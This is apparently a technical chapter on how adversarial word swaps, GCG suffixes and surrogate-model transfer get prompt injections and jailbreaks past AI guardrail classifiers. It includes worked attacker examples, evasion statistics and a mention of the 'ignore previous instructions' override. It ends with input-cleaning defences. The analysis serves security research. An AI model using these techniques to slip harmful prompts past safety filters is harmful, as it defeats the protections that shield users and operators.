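Each of the twelve character techniques changes a prompt in the same way regardless of which words the guardrail reacts to. An attacker can instead find the few words that most affect the verdict and change only those. The attacker first ranks the words by how much each contributes to the guardrail's score, then replaces them in that order with words of similar meaning until the guardrail labels the prompt benign or no useful replacement remains.

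Researchers developed these attacks against ordinary text classifiers. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that classified "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" made the model classify the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

The paper presents an open-source library that builds every attack from four parts. A goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, which for a guardrail means the classifier labels the text benign. A transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms for a word, and constraints reject the ones that alter the text too much. A search method chooses which of the remaining changes to try on the classifier. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts attacks from the wider literature by the same four parts. Many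 published attacks differ from each other in only one or two parts.

The constraints are especially important in attacks on guardrails. Without them, the search could turn a hostile instruction into a harmless one, and the benign label would then be correct.

### Ranking by gradient

An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every possible word swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. For a swap at one position in the text:

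change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. The attacker looks for the word and replacement that give the largest positive value.

The estimate takes far less computing than testing every swap. A 20-word prompt and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow about 600,000 single swaps, and testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier. The gradient method needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. To combine several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the few most promising altered texts after each change and compute new gradients for each.

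The main tests of the method used a news classifier that processes text character by character. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. The attack could alter up to 10% of the characters in a text, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label.

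### Ranking by score or by verdict

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can delete each word in turn and record how far the score falls:

importance of a word = score of the full prompt − score without the word

Ranking the words in a 20-word prompt by importance takes 21 classifier runs, one on the full text and one with each word deleted. The ranking doesn't show which words the attacker can replace, because an important word may have no synonym that lowers the score.

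Some services return only a verdict. Deleting one word usually doesn't change it, so most words tie for the lowest importance score. The attacker can either try replacements more or less at random until the verdict changes, which may take many queries, or use a word ranking from another model.

### A worked example

Take an invented classifier that reacts to three words, A, B and C. It adds up the weights of the words present and a constant, called the bias:

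z = −2 + 2.5 (if A is present) + 1.0 (if B is present) + 0.8 (if C is present)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any prompt that scores 0.6 or more.

| Change to the prompt | z | Score | Drop in score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 0.91 | – | Blocked |
| Remove A | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | Allowed |
| Remove B | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.12 | Blocked |
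| Remove C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 | Blocked |
| Replace A with a synonym weighted 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | Allowed |

The attacker should start with A. Removing it gets the prompt past the classifier but may destroy the instruction, while replacing it with the synonym also gets the prompt past and keeps the meaning mostly intact. Working on B and C would be wasted effort, since the prompt still scores 0.62 with both removed.

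An attacker who sees only verdicts could also find A here, because it is the only word whose removal changes the verdict. But if the threshold were 0.4, the software would block the prompt whichever single word was removed, so the attacker could not tell which word matters most.

The example also shows how inaccurate a gradient estimate can be. If we treat each word's weight as a one-number embedding, the gradient of the score with respect to that number is score × (1 − score), or 0.083 for the original prompt. The formula from *HotFlip*, applied to the score instead of the loss, predicts that replacing A changes the score by (0.2 − 2.5) × 0.083, or −0.19. That would leave the prompt at 0.72 and still blocked, but its actual score after the replacement is 0.50.

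The gradient still gets the order right, predicting drops of 0.21, 0.08 and 0.07 for removing A, B and C. It underestimates A's effect because it measures the slope at the current score, and the logistic curve gets steeper as the score falls toward 0.5.

This kind of error is harder to avoid with text than with pictures. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, and the slope predicts the effect of such small changes well, but an attacker can't move partway from "perfect" to "spotless". Every swap is a jump to another point in the embedding space, and a real classifier's score may curve in any direction along the way. Following the gradient may also lead to a point where no word lies. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the classifier on them to get their real scores.

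### The eight methods in the Mindgard study

Hackett and colleagues attacked the guardrails with eight published methods from the TextAttack library. The table groups them by how they choose words and what they change, as described in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* and *Attack Recipes API*.

| Method | How it chooses words | What it changes | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Importance ranking | Whole words, using similar embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
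| BERT-Attack | Importance ranking | Whole words, using BERT's guesses for the gap | Sentence similarity, number of words changed |
| BAE | Importance ranking | Whole words, using BERT's guesses for the gap | Sentence similarity |
| PWWS | Importance combined with the effect of the best synonym | Whole words, using a thesaurus | The thesaurus itself |
| Alzantot | Genetic algorithm, no ranking | Whole words, using similar embeddings | Word similarity, fluency, share of words changed |
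| TextBugger | Importance ranking | Letters within words | Sentence similarity |
| DeepWordBug | Importance ranking | Letters within words | Number of letter edits |
| Pruthi | Direct trial of typos, no ranking | Letters within words | Word length, one word by default |

The genetic algorithm works much like the search in *Bad Characters*, building new altered prompts from the most successful earlier ones. Pruthi's method tries typing errors and keeps the most damaging one. Three of the eight methods change letters, so they overlap with character injection, but they alter only a few chosen words.

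None of the eight methods uses gradients in these versions, and TextAttack labels its version of TextBugger "black-box". The library does include gradient methods, such as HotFlip and A2T, and describes A2T's ranking as gradient-based. If Hackett and colleagues ran the standard versions, all their results for the eight came from scores or verdicts, and keeping the guardrail's weights secret wouldn't have prevented the attacks.

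Gradients don't necessarily make an attack stronger. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on the same small sentiment classifier, which was right 77.30% of the time on unaltered text. HotFlip reduced its accuracy to 64.57%, while TextFooler, which needs only scores, reduced it to 2.23%. This is probably because HotFlip limits changes more tightly. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they allowed only one or two swaps, between words of the same part of speech with very similar embeddings. They found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

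Training on attacked text protected the sentiment classifier only partially. After Morris and colleagues trained it on examples from TextFooler, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell to 61.85%.

### Results on the guardrails

The table compares the average evasion rates of the eight methods and the twelve character techniques against three of the guardrails, on the same 476 prompt injections.

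| Guardrail | Eight word methods | Twelve character techniques |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 95.18% | 77.32% |
| Prompt Shields | 62.91% | 71.98% |
| Prompt Guard | 2.76% | 70.44% |

ProtectAI v1 missed many of these 476 injections before they were altered, but the word methods clearly made it worse. It caught between 75 and 249 of the unaltered injections, depending on how the study's baseline divides between injections and jailbreaks, and about 23 after an average attack. So at least 69% of the injections it had caught got through once altered. By the same calculation, character injection may have had no effect on this guardrail.

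For Prompt Shields, the minimum is between 16 and 54%. This effect is weaker than that of character injection. That is expected because the service returns only verdicts, and six of the eight methods depend on small differences in score to rank the words.

Prompt Guard is the most surprising case, because character injection got past it 70% of the time and the word methods almost never did. Letter changes alone don't explain the gap, because three of the eight word methods also change letters and rarely succeeded. If the average counts the eight methods equally, their rates for Prompt Guard add up to about 22%, so those three can't have averaged more than about 7%. The gap is probably mainly due to how much of the prompt changes. Prompt Guard apparently still recognises an injection when a few words are misspelled or replaced, but a technique that alters every word leaves no familiar text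 to recognise.

Very high scores may also have protected Prompt Guard. It scores a blunt order to ignore previous instructions at about 0.9999, which corresponds to a z of about 9.2 in the invented classifier. A swap that lowers z by 2.3, like the one that defeated that classifier, would still leave the score at 0.999. Reaching 0.5 would take four such swaps, and the constraints may not allow that many. Testing this explanation would require comparing Prompt Guard's scores on the 476 injections with those of ProtectAI v1.

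The low figure could also be partly an artefact. The first Prompt Guard labels injections and jailbreaks separately, and by default the methods stop at any change of label. If the researchers kept the labels separate, a search could have stopped when the label changed from one kind of attack to the other, even though the guardrail would still have blocked the prompt.

Prompt Guard's resistance to small changes doesn't extend to complete rewriting. In *SelfGrader* (2026), an attack called TAP got past Prompt Guard 93% of the time. TAP uses a program to write new jailbreaks based on feedback from the target model and the guardrail. The comparison with small changes is rough because this test used different prompts and possibly a newer version of Prompt Guard.

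Several of the word-changing methods got only nine of the 78 jailbreaks, or 11.5%, past Prompt Shields. These were probably the same nine it missed before any words were changed, in which case changing the words didn't help. Replacing one suspicious phrase in a long jailbreak probably does little when many others remain.

### Whether the meaning survives

These evasion rates are dangerous only if the altered prompts keep their original meaning. In an example from Hackett and colleagues, "sensitive information" became "specific information", which reads naturally but means something different. The library's assistant should refuse a visitor who asks for sensitive information about its readers, but a request for specific information about them could be a question about how many there are.

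Whether the guardrail made a mistake in such a case depends on the rest of the prompt and on what the guardrail is meant to detect. If the prompt still tells the model to ignore its instructions, a guardrail meant to detect overrides has missed a real attack, even though the attacker's request is now vaguer. For a classifier meant to detect harmful requests, such as Llama Guard, the benign label may be correct.

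The automatic constraints can easily let such a swap through. BERT proposes words that fit the gap, and in "the film was ___" both "good" and "bad" fit. BAE then uses a second model to compare the meaning of the whole text before and after the swap, but in a long prompt, one changed adjective may barely affect that comparison. Similar embeddings don't guarantee similar meanings either, because words that occur in the same contexts, including opposites, tend to have similar embeddings. TextFooler and Alzantot reduce this problem by using embeddings that other researchers adjusted to push opposites apart.

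Even Ebrahimi and colleagues' strict rules for swapping whole words allowed doubtful swaps. Most of their printed examples are reasonable, such as "pleasing" to "satisfying", but one replaces "exudes" with "infuses" in a sentence about an actor who exudes none of the charm. They warn that changing words is much more likely to alter the meaning than changing a few characters. When they tested the character changes on people, median accuracy at sorting news stories was 87.49% on clean text and 85.71% on altered text.

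A better test would give the underlying model both the original injection and the altered one, then compare what the model does. Hackett and colleagues published no success rates from such checks, so an unknown share of the 95.18% for ProtectAI v1 may come from prompts that no longer contained a harmful request.

### Adding a token instead of changing a word

An attacker can avoid changing a prompt's meaning by leaving every word in place and adding a few tokens at the end. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to jailbreak LLMs. It starts with arbitrary tokens after the prompt. It then uses gradients to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best candidate, repeating these steps many times. The final suffix usually looks like gibberish.

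Bassani and Sanchez used GCG to attack the fifteen guardrail models from their study of typos and ciphers. The table shows how many of the 100 unsafe prompts each model missed with different numbers of added tokens.

| Model | No added tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 8% | 40% | 93% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 32% | 77% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 54% | 95% | 100% |
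| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all fifteen | 7% | 44.5% | 78% | 96% |

Adding a single token got 44.5% of the prompts past the guardrails on average. Prompts that the guardrails already missed explain little of this, since across all the models, at least 40% of the prompts they had caught unaltered got past them with one extra token. The two-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3.1 resisted single tokens best, possibly because its developers had included GCG suffixes in its training data, but four tokens still got past it almost every time.

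These results need white-box access, unlike those for the eight word methods. They are also more serious, because the underlying model receives the original request intact, followed by one odd token, and should have no trouble understanding it. The model could still refuse. Bassani and Sanchez did not test whether one suffix could defeat both the guardrail and the underlying model, but they consider it plausible, since the original GCG attack used 20 tokens to jailbreak LLMs and four were enough for the guardrails.

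Some suffixes that work in the laboratory may also be impossible to type, because GCG chooses tokens directly. If the search picks "read" followed by "ing", typing the same text may produce the single token "reading". *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a check that catches such suffixes by tokenizing the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 GCG runs on LLMs, it rejected 2% more candidates than earlier checks, which tokenized only the suffix. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the earlier checks were impossible to produce from text. If Bassani and Sanchez used a looser check, their rates may be slightly higher than an attacker who has to type the prompt could achieve.

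### *Reflex-Guard* and attacks aimed at the guardrail itself

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflex-Guard* that their more recent guardrail caught all 60 of the prompts with GCG-style suffixes that they tried. The prompts scored 0.79 on average, against a threshold of 0.25. Like NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, Reflex-Guard turns each prompt into an embedding and classifies it with decision trees.

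They attribute the result to the way the embedding model summarises a prompt, by averaging the numbers it computes for each token. When a four-token suffix follows a 36-token prompt, the suffix makes up only a tenth of the average. An LLM guardrail doesn't average in this way. Its verdict is the next token it generates after reading the prompt, so a suffix near the end may have more influence. But a well-chosen suffix could also change the embedding model's numbers for all the other tokens, because the model computes each token's numbers from the whole text.

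The two studies also tested different attacks. Bassani and Sanchez searched for tokens that would fool each specific guardrail. Ahmed and colleagues considered only black-box attacks and left attackers who know the embedding model or the classifier to future work. Their examples of GCG-style suffixes are repeated punctuation and bracketed noise. Reflex-Guard caught all 60 GCG-style prompts, which shows that it can detect a harmful request despite such noise, but not that it would withstand a suffix optimised against it. Even for similar noise, 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

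Wording without any noise was much more effective. Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a method that breaks a request into pieces and places them in a harmless-looking frame such as a research question. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 and blocked none of 2,000 harmless prompts. But they also report that most of the DrAttack scores were between 0.019 and 0.023, which is inconsistent with that result because those scores are below even the lower threshold. Operators should test the lower threshold on their own data before relying on it.

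Attacks designed for a particular defence have often succeeded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of these adaptive attacks. Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% in tests on twelve defences. A defence's perfect score against suffixes made for other models is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attack.

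A few developers have tested attacks aimed at their own guardrails. *SelfGrader* reports a success rate of zero for a random search adapted to its guardrail. This is better evidence than Reflex-Guard's, but a random search doesn't use gradients, and a stronger search might succeed.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a test closer to the word methods, on a guardrail that combines several checks, one of which compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. An LLM repeatedly replaced words in jailbreaks with synonyms to make them look less like the stored ones, and more of them got past that check. But the guardrail as a whole caught more of the altered prompts than of the originals, possibly because the rewording weakened patterns that another check uses to tell the prompts apart. The attack targeted only the comparison with stored jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how the guardrail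 would handle synonyms chosen to lower the scores of all its checks at once.

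## Transfer from an open classifier to a closed one

An attacker who gets only verdicts from Prompt Shields, the closed target, can develop an attack on an open guardrail, the surrogate, and then use it on the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the target.

In the simplest form of transfer, the attacker alters a prompt until the surrogate labels it benign, then sends it to the target. This takes only one query to the target, but the prompt's score has to fall below a threshold the attacker has never seen.

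An attacker can also transfer only a word importance ranking, using the surrogate to find which words to change and then trying replacements on the target. Each attempt requires a query to the target, but the surrogate only has to rank the words in a useful order.

An attacker can also build a surrogate by training a model on the target's classifications. This takes many queries before the attack begins, but the surrogate should resemble the target more closely than a model someone else trained for another purpose.

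### The same prompt in two classifiers

The invented classifier that reacts to the words A, B and C can serve as the surrogate. Replacing A with a synonym lowered its score from 0.91 to 0.50, which got the prompt under the threshold of 0.6. Suppose the target has the same form and threshold but learned different weights:

z = −2 + 1.6 (if A is present) + 1.5 (if B is present) + 0.9 (if C is present)

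The synonym for A has a weight of 0.4 in the target, compared with 0.2 in the surrogate.

| | Surrogate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original prompt | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Score with A replaced | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Verdict with A replaced | Allowed | Blocked |
| Drop in score when A is removed | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Drop in score when B is removed | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Drop in score when C is removed | 0.09 | 0.13 |

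The finished prompt fails against the target, but the ranking is still right. An attacker who follows it replaces A, gets blocked and moves on to B. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a z of about 0.4, and replacing A has brought the target's z down to 0.8. Any synonym for B with a weight of 1.1 or less will therefore get the prompt through. A synonym for C would need a weight of 0.5 or less.

The surrogate poorly estimates how much each word matters in the target. Removing A lowers the surrogate's score almost four times as much as removing B, while in the target the two words have nearly equal weight. If the target's weight for B were 1.7, the surrogate's ranking would be wrong, but the attacker would still find both words within a few queries.

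The finished prompt failed partly because the attacker stopped as soon as the surrogate's verdict changed. If the attacker had gone on to replace B while still working on the surrogate, the prompt might have got past both classifiers. But replacing a second word increases the risk of changing the prompt's meaning.

### Why attacks transfer

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured transfer between classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained five models of each type on separate batches of 10,000 images, altered test images to fool one model, and tested the others on them. Among logistic regression models, which work like the invented classifiers, more than 94% of the altered images also fooled the other models. Among neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The models had no training images in common, so similar data for the same task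 can be enough for transfer, even if the attacker doesn't have the target's data.

Transfer between different types of model varied far more. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which type of model the researchers used to make them. For a neural network, the range was 0.82% to 38.27%. The changes in images made to fool a decision tree were only about a tenth as large as those in the other images, so a weaker attack may explain some of the low rates.

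Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an explanation from gradients. Suppose the attacker can move an input by a distance of at most ε. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and g the gradient of the target's. For a small change, the best move against the surrogate follows its gradient:

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Here ‖ĝ‖ is the length of the gradient. The same move changes the target's loss by approximately:

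δ · g = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the transferred attack does as much damage as one computed on the target itself. The attack does almost nothing if the gradients are unrelated, because cos θ is then near 0. The length ‖g‖ depends only on the target, so a model whose loss rises steeply after small changes is easier to attack from any surrogate.

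For the two invented classifiers, the gradients with respect to the three words point along the weights, (2.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (1.6, 1.5, 0.9). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.93, so a small move computed on the surrogate has 93% of the effect on the target that the best move of the same size would have. The finished prompt still failed because the attacker, instead of making a small move along the gradient, changed one word completely and left the other two alone, with no margin for a target that reacts less to that word.

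The complexity of the surrogate also affects transfer. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks and dips that depend on the particular training examples, so an attack may settle on a peak that would vanish after retraining on a fresh sample. A simpler model's loss varies less between training sets, so an attack on it is more likely to exploit something the target has also learned. Demontis and colleagues conclude that simpler models usually make better surrogates, while complex targets tend to have larger gradients and be easier to fool. They caution that such comparisons of complexity hold only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

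They also built their attacks to maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer, instead of stopping just past the decision boundary, because earlier work had shown that high-confidence examples transfer better. The invented example failed because it was only just past the boundary.

The experiments support the theory for digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiment, the surrogate and the target learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target. None of the experiments tested language models, and the formula assumes either tiny changes to the input or a nearly linear classifier. The formula can explain why one guardrail makes a better surrogate than another, but it can't predict how many reworded prompts will get through.

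A related explanation is that the regions containing successful attacks on each model overlap. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that transferable attacks can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. Two models' regions are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions. Cox and Bunzel suggest estimating the overlap with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Computing it requires both networks' internal activations, so an outsider can't use it to find the best surrogate for a closed service. Their paper is a proposal and reports no new experiments.

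### Guardrails built on related encoders

Many guardrails are built from the same base model. ProtectAI fine-tuned both versions of its detector from DeBERTa-v3-base. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights, so both versions began with the same embeddings and layers and may still react to many of the same words. Developers also train on overlapping public collections of jailbreaks, which would teach their guardrails to associate similar phrases with attacks. Sharing base models and training data should make the guardrails' gradients more similar.

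There is some evidence for this from image classifiers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found strong transfer between closely related architectures, such as a small and a large DenseNet. They compared the parts of an image that the two models relied on and found them visually similar.

However, classifiers whose base models share a family name aren't necessarily this similar. Prompt Guard's base model, mDeBERTa-v3-base, is a multilingual version of ProtectAI's. But Prompt Guard's embedding table alone has more parameters than ProtectAI's entire detector, which has 184 million, so the two must have different vocabularies and may split an altered word differently.

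The classifiers also differ greatly in how easily rewording fools them. The eight word-level methods nearly always got injections past the first version of ProtectAI's detector and hardly ever past Prompt Guard. Finished prompts developed on ProtectAI's detector would probably do little better against Prompt Guard than ones developed on Prompt Guard itself. Transfer can't achieve much against a target that resists the attack, however well the two models align.

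Other guardrails, such as Vijil's detector and NVIDIA's random forest, are further apart. A random forest has no useful gradient, since a small change in its input usually doesn't change any decision tree's output. Demontis and colleagues point out that attackers can get around this by computing gradients on a different kind of model and relying on the attack to transfer. Microsoft doesn't publish the design of Prompt Shields in enough detail to show which open guardrail it most resembles.

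Transfer matters mainly for attacks that need information about the classifier, such as word changes and optimised suffixes. Character injection depends on it much less, because a program can alter the characters without using a classifier.

### Rankings from ProtectAI v2 against Prompt Shields

Hackett and colleagues tested whether word rankings from an open classifier transfer to a commercial guardrail. They ran their eight word-changing methods against Prompt Shields twice. The direct attack used only Prompt Shields' verdicts, while the other run used word rankings from ProtectAI v2 to alter the prompts before sending them to Prompt Shields.

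The table converts the published percentages into counts, out of 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks.

| Method | Injections, direct | Injections, with ranking | Jailbreaks, direct | Jailbreaks, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 292 | 341 | 12 | 15 |
| Alzantot | 295 | 343 | 10 | 10 |
| TextFooler | 300 | 343 | 9 | 10 |
| BAE | 300 | 338 | 9 | 10 |
| BERT-Attack | 311 | 348 | 9 | 11 |
| DeepWordBug | 303 | 321 | 12 | 14 |
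| TextBugger | 333 | 337 | 9 | 12 |
| Pruthi | 296 | 293 | 11 | 9 |

Seven of the eight methods got more injections past Prompt Shields with the borrowed rankings. The average gain was 29 prompts, or about 6 percentage points. PWWS gained the most, with 49 prompts, equivalent to 27% of the 184 injections that its direct attack had left blocked. Prompts that Prompt Shields misses even when unaltered should be counted both with and without the borrowed rankings, so they inflate the gain much less than they inflate the evasion rates.

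For jailbreaks, six of the eight methods improved, but none by more than three prompts. These gains look larger in the paper's column of changes, which reports them relative to the starting rate. The column lists TextBugger's increase from 9 to 12 jailbreaks as 33.33%, its largest figure, and PWWS's 49 extra injections as 16.78%. Prompt Shields missed 8 of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks. With so few prompts, an increase of one to three could easily be chance.

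The surrogate may be one reason for the weak result on jailbreaks. ProtectAI states that it did not train v2 to detect them, so Hackett and colleagues left it out of their other jailbreak tests. Its scores might still identify an override phrase inside a jailbreak, but they may not be reliable for the rest of the text. The length of jailbreaks probably also limits how much any ranking can help.

On injections, the five methods that replace whole words gained 37 to 49 prompts each, while the three that change letters ranged from a loss of 3 to a gain of 18. A possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that two guardrails may rely on the same words but respond differently to a misspelling because their tokenizers split it differently.

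The result for Alzantot is harder to explain, because its standard form doesn't rank words, yet it gained 48 injections, almost as many as PWWS. The researchers may have added a ranking step, or something else may have differed between the two runs. A comparison with random rankings would help settle this. The direct attack, whose rankings were mostly tied, is only a rough substitute.

The direct attacks in this test average 63.8% on injections, but the paper elsewhere gives 62.91% for what should be the same attacks. If repeated runs differ by about a point, the changes for TextBugger and Pruthi are not meaningful, though the larger gains still are.

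The test gives fair evidence that a ranking from one open guardrail can help an attacker evade one closed guardrail, though Hackett and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. They didn't measure how similar the two guardrails are, or report whether prompts developed entirely against ProtectAI v2 would have got past Prompt Shields unchanged. Their attacker could send Prompt Shields as many queries as needed, so the ranking made the search more effective but didn't replace it.

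### Image guardrails with almost no transfer

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that finished attacks on image guardrails hardly transferred at all. The study attacked four models that screen an image together with a text prompt. The attacks were meant to make the guardrail block harmless images, the opposite of the error an evader wants. The method makes faint changes to a photo until the guardrail's image encoder represents it much like a collection of unsafe pictures.

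Each guardrail model blocked 75.6% to 85.9% of the photos that the researchers had altered using that model. The other three models blocked only 0.7% to 3.7% of these photos. The models flagged at most 0.4% of the original photos, so the attack did affect other models, but too little to be useful in practice.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' different image encoders. Attacks didn't transfer even between two of the four models, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which have a similar architecture and appear to come from the same project. Similar guardrail design apparently isn't enough for transfer when the encoders differ. This fits the theory of aligned gradients, since the attack targets a particular place in one encoder's representation, and the same pixels may map to a quite different place in another's.

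Shi and colleagues sent finished images to a new model unchanged, whereas Hackett and colleagues kept adjusting their prompts against the target, Prompt Shields. Both results can therefore be true. The invented classifiers show how a finished example can fail while the ranking used to make it remains useful.

An attacker who tried to make image attacks transfer might do better than these figures suggest. The study assumes the attacker is a rival company that wants to disrupt a competitor's service without affecting its own guardrail. Low transfer is an advantage for that attacker, so the researchers had no reason to look for changes that work on several encoders at once. Text attacks might also transfer better than image attacks, though a study of images can't confirm it. An image attack can use thousands of tiny pixel changes that affect only one encoder, while a synonym swap has to use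 real words, which most language encoders represent in broadly similar ways.

### Whether a hardened model makes a better surrogate

Developers often harden a classifier through adversarial training, which teaches it the correct answers for inputs altered to fool it. If the developer publishes the hardened model, an attacker can use it as a surrogate. Two recent studies of image classifiers disagree about how useful a hardened surrogate is.

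Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures in this way and compared hardened and ordinary surrogates on some of them. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 existing models. The table shows the targets' average error rates under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A higher rate means stronger transfer.

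| Study | Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Ordinary | 67.12% | 51.91% |
| Awad and colleagues | Hardened | 73.42% | 86.84% |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Ordinary | 57.43% | 30.04% |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Hardened (median robustness) | 32.38% | 32.56% |

Both studies found that hardened surrogates work better against hardened targets, by 35 points in one study and less than 3 in the other. Against ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found hardened surrogates somewhat better, while Fenaux and colleagues found them 25 points worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, even the best hardened surrogate was 49 points worse.

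Awad and colleagues attribute their result to what the models learn. In their example, a hardened model recognised an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Disrupting the bird's shape should fool many models, whereas disrupting the texture may fool only those that use the same texture.

The size of the changes could account for much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues hardened their models against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, then attacked with changes of up to 16. Fenaux and colleagues limited attacks on ImageNet to 4 levels, and took their hardened models from a public benchmark that tests robustness to changes of the same size. Light hardening might steer an attack towards features that many models share while keeping the surrogate similar to ordinary models, whereas heavier hardening might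 make the surrogate too different from ordinary models. Testing this would require varying the strength of hardening and the size of the attack together, which neither study did.

Results from one attack in the larger study, LGV, support the idea that hardening itself reduces transfer to ordinary targets. LGV first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues think may undo its hardening. On CIFAR-10, LGV attacks built on the most robust surrogate produced an error rate of 95.48% on ordinary targets, almost as high as the 98.43% for ordinary surrogates.

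How robust the surrogate was seemed to matter less than whether it was hardened at all. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten hardened CIFAR-10 models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks built on it worked against other hardened models fell between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

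If the point both studies agree on also holds for text, an open guardrail trained on altered prompts would be a better surrogate than an ordinary one for a closed guardrail trained the same way. Hackett and colleagues' work on ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Shields can't show whether this is true, because they compared no other surrogate and Microsoft's training methods aren't public.

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

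An attacker who finds no suitable open model can train one to imitate the target. Papernot and colleagues did this with digit classifiers that they had trained on services hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained each imitation using only the labels the target returned, starting with 100 images and generating more from those. After 800 queries, they altered images to fool the imitation and sent them to the real classifier. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

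The imitation was a logistic regression model. The researchers found that Amazon's service also used logistic regression, which probably helped the attack. Google had not disclosed its method. In separate tests on the researchers' own classifiers, neural network imitations gave the same label as the original for about 77 to 83% of test images, or 48% when the original was a decision tree. An imitation can therefore be useful for attacks even if it often disagrees with its target.

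Prompts are a harder case than digits because every digit image has the same 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, while prompts vary in length, language and subject, and each verdict reveals only whether the guardrail blocked the text. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report training close imitations of LLM guardrails from the visible responses of commercial chat systems, rather than from the allow-or-block labels of a separate classifier.

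## Cleaning the input before it is classified

Character injection works without a surrogate model, but ordinary software can undo much of it. Software can find a zero-width space by its code point, and Unicode publishes tables that map full-width letters to their standard forms and Cyrillic letters to their Latin look-alikes. An operator can use these tables to clean a prompt before the guardrail classifies it. But each table covers only some alterations, and many people need the same characters for everyday writing.

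### Three cleaning steps

The first step is to normalise the input with NFKC, the form that converts full-width letters to ordinary ones. NFKC merges versions of the same character that may look different, such as a circled 1 and an ordinary 1. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls these compatibility equivalents.

The second step, confusable mapping, replaces a character with one it resembles. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo counts about 6,565 entries in Unicode's list of confusables, including the Cyrillic "а".

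The third step deletes what Unicode calls default-ignorable characters, which normally have no visible shape of their own.

| Character | NFKC | Confusable mapping | Deleting ignorable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Become ordinary letters | Only some become ordinary letters | No change |
| Cyrillic "а" | No change | Becomes Latin "a" | No change |
| Zero-width space | No change | No change | Deleted |
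| Tags | No change | No change | Deleted |
| Variation selectors | No change | No change | Deleted |

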